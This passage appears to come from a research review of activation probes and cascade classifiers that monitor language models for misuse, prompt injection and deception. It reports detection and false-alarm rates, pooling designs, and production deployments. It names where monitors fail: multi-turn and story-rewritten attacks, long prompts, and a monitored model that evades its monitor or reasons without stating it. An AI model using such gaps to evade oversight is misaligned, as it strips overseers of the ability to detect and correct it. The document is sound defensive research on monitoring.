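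Activations clearly helped on the first two tests. At the 5% setting, monitors using only text features caught 38% and 61%, while monitors using only activations caught 50% and 72%. Some of the misses came from cautious thresholds. Models Under Pressure had only 69 normal calibration cases, so the threshold had to be the highest of their scores. That threshold flagged only 0.7% of normal test inputs, and one closer to a true 5% would have caught more. The LASR figures are less reliable because 207 of the 969 test requests also appear in the training data. On the other 762, the combined monitor caught 71%.

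AgentDojo tests prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in something the agent reads, such as an email or a web page. Gao ran an agent based on Qwen2.5 7B ten times on each case, and the monitor read the agent's activations just after the hidden instruction arrived. A case counts as caught if the monitor flags any run in which the agent goes on to obey the instruction, and as a false alarm if it flags any run in which the agent doesn't.

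One AgentDojo monitor, which averaged activations over the whole input, had an AUROC of 0.922, but at the 5% setting it caught none of the 38 cases with an unsafe attempt. Another, which read only the last token, caught 20 of the 38 at the 10% setting, but it also raised false alarms on 14 of the 75 cases with a safe attempt (18.7%). Adding text features increased the false alarms to 15 (20.0%). If the test cases had resembled the calibration cases, the last-token monitor would have had only about a 0.2% chance of raising 14 or more false alarms. The two sets contained different user tasks, which alone may have raised the rate.

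The samples are so small that a monitor that catches none of 38 cases could still have a true detection rate of up to about 9%, and the true false-positive rate, measured at 18.7%, could be anywhere from 11% to 29%. Gao had required at least 40 unsafe cases in advance and therefore labels the AgentDojo evidence insufficient. The contrast between the AUROC of 0.922 and the detection rate of zero also exaggerates the problem somewhat, because the AUROC compares single attempts while the detection rate counts whole cases. The last-token monitor's AUROC over whole cases was 0.80.

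The results also depend heavily on how many times the agent tries each task. When Gao used one attempt per case instead of ten, the text-feature monitor's detection rate at the 10% setting ranged from 5% to 94%, depending on the attempt.

Gao set no alarm threshold for ST-WebAgentBench, so there is no detection rate to report. The test set contained 2,237 agent steps, but the calibration set had only 23 independent normal task templates, and certifying even a 10% false-alarm rate requires at least 29.

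An additional experiment on LASR suggests that choosing a probe by its AUROC can mean picking the wrong one. Gao trained a probe specifically for false-positive rates below 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% setting it caught 81% instead of 78% and raised fewer false alarms. The evidence is weak because Gao had already seen the test results, and a version aimed at the 5% setting caught less than before.

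Gao also notes that a frozen network computes its activations from the text it has read, so they can't contain information that is absent from that text. In theory, a text monitor with unlimited ability could therefore always do at least as well as a probe. A probe's practical advantage is that the network has already done most of the computation. On AgentDojo, adding activations to the text features brought no improvement.

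### Long prompts and the pooling step

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind developed probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers trained the probes on activations from short prompts, because training on long ones cost 22 times as much. They then tested the probes on prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens, mostly computer code.

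A probe of this kind scores every token, and a pooling step combines the token scores into one score for the prompt. The simplest method is to take the mean, but this can miss a short attack in a long prompt. If an attacker's request takes up 100 tokens in a prompt of 900,000, those tokens make up only 1/9,000 of the mean's weight, so their scores barely affect it.

Using the highest token score avoids this dilution, but every token becomes another chance for a false alarm. If the scores of normal tokens were independent and Gaussian, a threshold that flags 1% of normal prompts with 1,000 tokens would flag almost every normal prompt with 900,000 tokens, by the formula for repeated checks. Real token scores depend on each other, so the effect is usually weaker, but the probe in the third row of the table still flagged most harmless long prompts.

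| Pooling | Harmless long prompts flagged | Attacks in long prompts missed |
|---|---|---|
| Mean over all tokens | 0.5% | 99% |
| Weighted mean, with learned weights | 0.0% | 88% |
| Highest token score | 82% | 0% |
| Highest average over ten tokens | 1.2% | 3.0% |
| Weighted mean, trained on long prompts | 1.2% | 1.3% |

The fourth row is the redesign that Kramár and colleagues selected. For each position t, it averages the scores v_j of the ten tokens up to t, using learned weights α_j,

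v̄_t = Σ α_j v_j / Σ α_j,

and then takes the highest of these averages over the whole prompt. A single odd token now has less influence, while an attack of a sentence or two can fill an entire window. The redesigned probe did nearly as well on long prompts as one trained on them, though it had only short prompts to learn from.

The redesigned probe still had difficulty with other changes in the input. It missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns of conversation and 42% of attacks that a language model had rewritten as part of a story. Gemini 2.5 Flash, given the same prompts as text, missed 14% and 21%.

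Kramár and colleagues compared the methods' overall performance using a weighted error that counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack. The redesigned probe's error was 2.6%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's was 2.0%. The main results therefore do not show the probe outperforming Flash, although the paper in places describes its probes as better than language models. But the probe is more than 10,000 times cheaper to run.

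### Sending doubtful cases to a second classifier

A cascade combines a monitor that uses little compute with one that uses more. In the Gemini version, the probe has two thresholds. It passes prompts that score below the lower one, flags those above the upper one, and sends the rest to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Kramár and colleagues got their lowest error with about 8% of prompts going to Flash, although an appendix lists the share as about 3%. The cascade had a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone, but the error bars are wide and overlap. The test sets also contained many attacks, so the share of prompts that fall between the thresholds could be quite different in ordinary traffic.

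A simpler cascade sends everything above a single threshold to the second classifier. Its false-positive rate is the share of normal cases that the probe flags times the share of those that the second classifier also flags. If the probe flags 5% of normal requests and the second classifier clears 99 out of 100 of them, the cascade's false-positive rate is 0.05%. The second classifier lowers the rate only if it makes different mistakes from the probe. Because it only receives what the probe flags, the cascade can't catch more attacks than the probe does.

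### A month of production traffic

Anthropic built a cascade of this kind to stop people from using Claude to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe how it works. A linear probe scores every exchange while Claude Sonnet 4.5 is answering. If the score passes a threshold, a language model fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the text of the exchange. The final score is

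0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

Here, too, the researchers had to prevent single tokens from setting off alarms. They average the probe's score over neighbouring tokens and train the probe with a loss that weights the highest-scoring tokens most. This loss heavily penalises a confident alarm anywhere in a harmless exchange, because one alarm is enough to stop an answer. It also lets the probe give a low score to the harmless beginning of an exchange that turns harmful later.

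The system ran on production traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 as a shadow deployment, which usually means scoring traffic without blocking it. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, which cleared about 109 of every 110 exchanges it received. The whole system would have refused 0.05% of traffic, or one query in 2,000. Since nearly all traffic is presumably harmless, 5.5% is roughly the probe's own false-positive rate. Used alone at that threshold, the probe would have refused about one request in 18.

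The system needs about one fortieth as much computation as Anthropic's earlier design, in which a language model checked every exchange. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, reports that the system adds about 1% to the computation needed to run the model.

The summary describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, while the paper defines it as the share of all queries refused. The two figures are close if harmful queries are very rare. If one query in 100,000 is harmful and 90% of harmful queries are detected, even this system would refuse about 55 harmless queries for each harmful one it refuses. That may be acceptable when a false alarm means one refused answer, but much less so if every alarm starts an investigation.

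Anthropic also reports that refusals fell by 87% from its first system's rate of 0.38%. The improvement is smaller in the paper's own comparison, where a later version of the first design refused 0.073% of production traffic and a cascade without a probe refused only 0.036%. The probe's clearest benefit is that it saves computation, since the cascade without one needed eight times as much.

To measure misses, testers spent about 1,700 hours making 198,000 attempts to break the system. They found one serious vulnerability, and no attack extracted detailed answers to all eight target questions. Testers of the cascade without a probe found five in 569,000 attempts, which is a higher rate, but with so few vulnerabilities the difference could easily be due to chance. A fixed collection of about 7,000 attempted attacks provides better evidence for the probe. On these, Cunningham and colleagues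 found that the probe's scores agreed less with a text classifier's than two text classifiers' scores did with each other, and that combining the probe with a text classifier stopped more attacks than either did alone.

### One threshold on different kinds of traffic

A false-positive rate measured on one kind of traffic can be very different on another. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) built a probe for Beam, a language model from Reflection AI. The probe keeps a running summary of the conversation and updates its score at every token. The researchers counted false positives per conversation when setting the threshold, because a single false alarm can interrupt a legitimate conversation. They had 3,846 harmless conversations, which would be enough to certify a false-positive rate of 0.1% if the conversations were independent.

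They then kept the thresholds fixed and measured false alarms on other data.

| Harmless traffic | Flagged at the 1% setting | Flagged at the 5% setting |
|---|---|---|
| Coding sessions | 0.09% | 0.56% |
| Single questions about cybersecurity | 2.0% | 5.7% |

The 5% setting flagged 5.4% of harmless test conversations from the same sources as the calibration data. It flagged coding sessions at only about a tenth of that rate, even though some ran to a million tokens. The calibration conversations were deliberately difficult and included many legitimate requests that resemble attacks. A company with mostly ordinary coding traffic could therefore get a false-alarm rate far below 5%, while a security firm using the same model might get one slightly above it.

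The probe's detection rate also varied with the type of input. At the 5% setting, it caught 93% of harmful passages in long agent conversations, compared with 73% for a text monitor based on Kimi K3. On single requests, the probe caught 79%, and the text monitors did better than the probe at low false-positive rates. The probe was trained on more than a million labelled passages, mostly from long agent conversations, which may have given it an advantage on that kind of data.

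Alfano and colleagues also replayed an automated attacker's successful attacks on Beam. The probe would have reduced the attacker's success rate from 8.3% to 0.56%, but at least one attack still got through for 16 of the 88 harmful behaviours tested. The attacker had no feedback from the probe, so it could not adapt its attacks to evade it.

### Known misuse and unknown anomalies

These systems are good evidence that a trained probe can filter traffic with little compute for kinds of misuse that its developers defined in advance. None of them uses a Mahalanobis or density detector. Developers trained each probe on thousands of labelled examples of one kind of harm. That harm is usually visible in the text, so a language model or a person can check whether an alarm is correct.

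A second-stage text classifier helps much less with covert deception, because a lie about a hidden goal can read exactly like an honest denial. The classifier would have little basis for clearing false alarms, so the monitor would be left with the probe's own false-positive rate. Researchers have mostly tested deception probes at false-positive rates of 1% or more.

Unknown anomalies are even harder to check, because a reviewer given an unusual activation may not know what to look for in the conversation. Developers can measure from production traffic how often such a detector raises an alarm, but not how many anomalies it misses. Anthropic could estimate misses for its weapons classifier by paying people to attack it, because everyone involved knew which questions the model should not answer. This method doesn't work for unanticipated behaviour, because nobody can list in advance what the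 detector should catch.

The monitored model might also work against the monitor. Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's systems are meant to stop users from misusing a model, and Alfano and colleagues leave open how well their probe would hold up against a model that tries to evade it. This matters more as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without stating its reasoning, and argues that such changes make it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy activation monitors.

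*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced the natural language autoencoder, which translates activations into text. One language model describes an activation in words, and a second tries to reconstruct the activation from that description. Neither needs labelled examples of deception, so in principle the tool could describe a problem that nobody had trained a probe to find.

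The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) describes the efficacy and limits of many monitoring techniques as "poorly understood".
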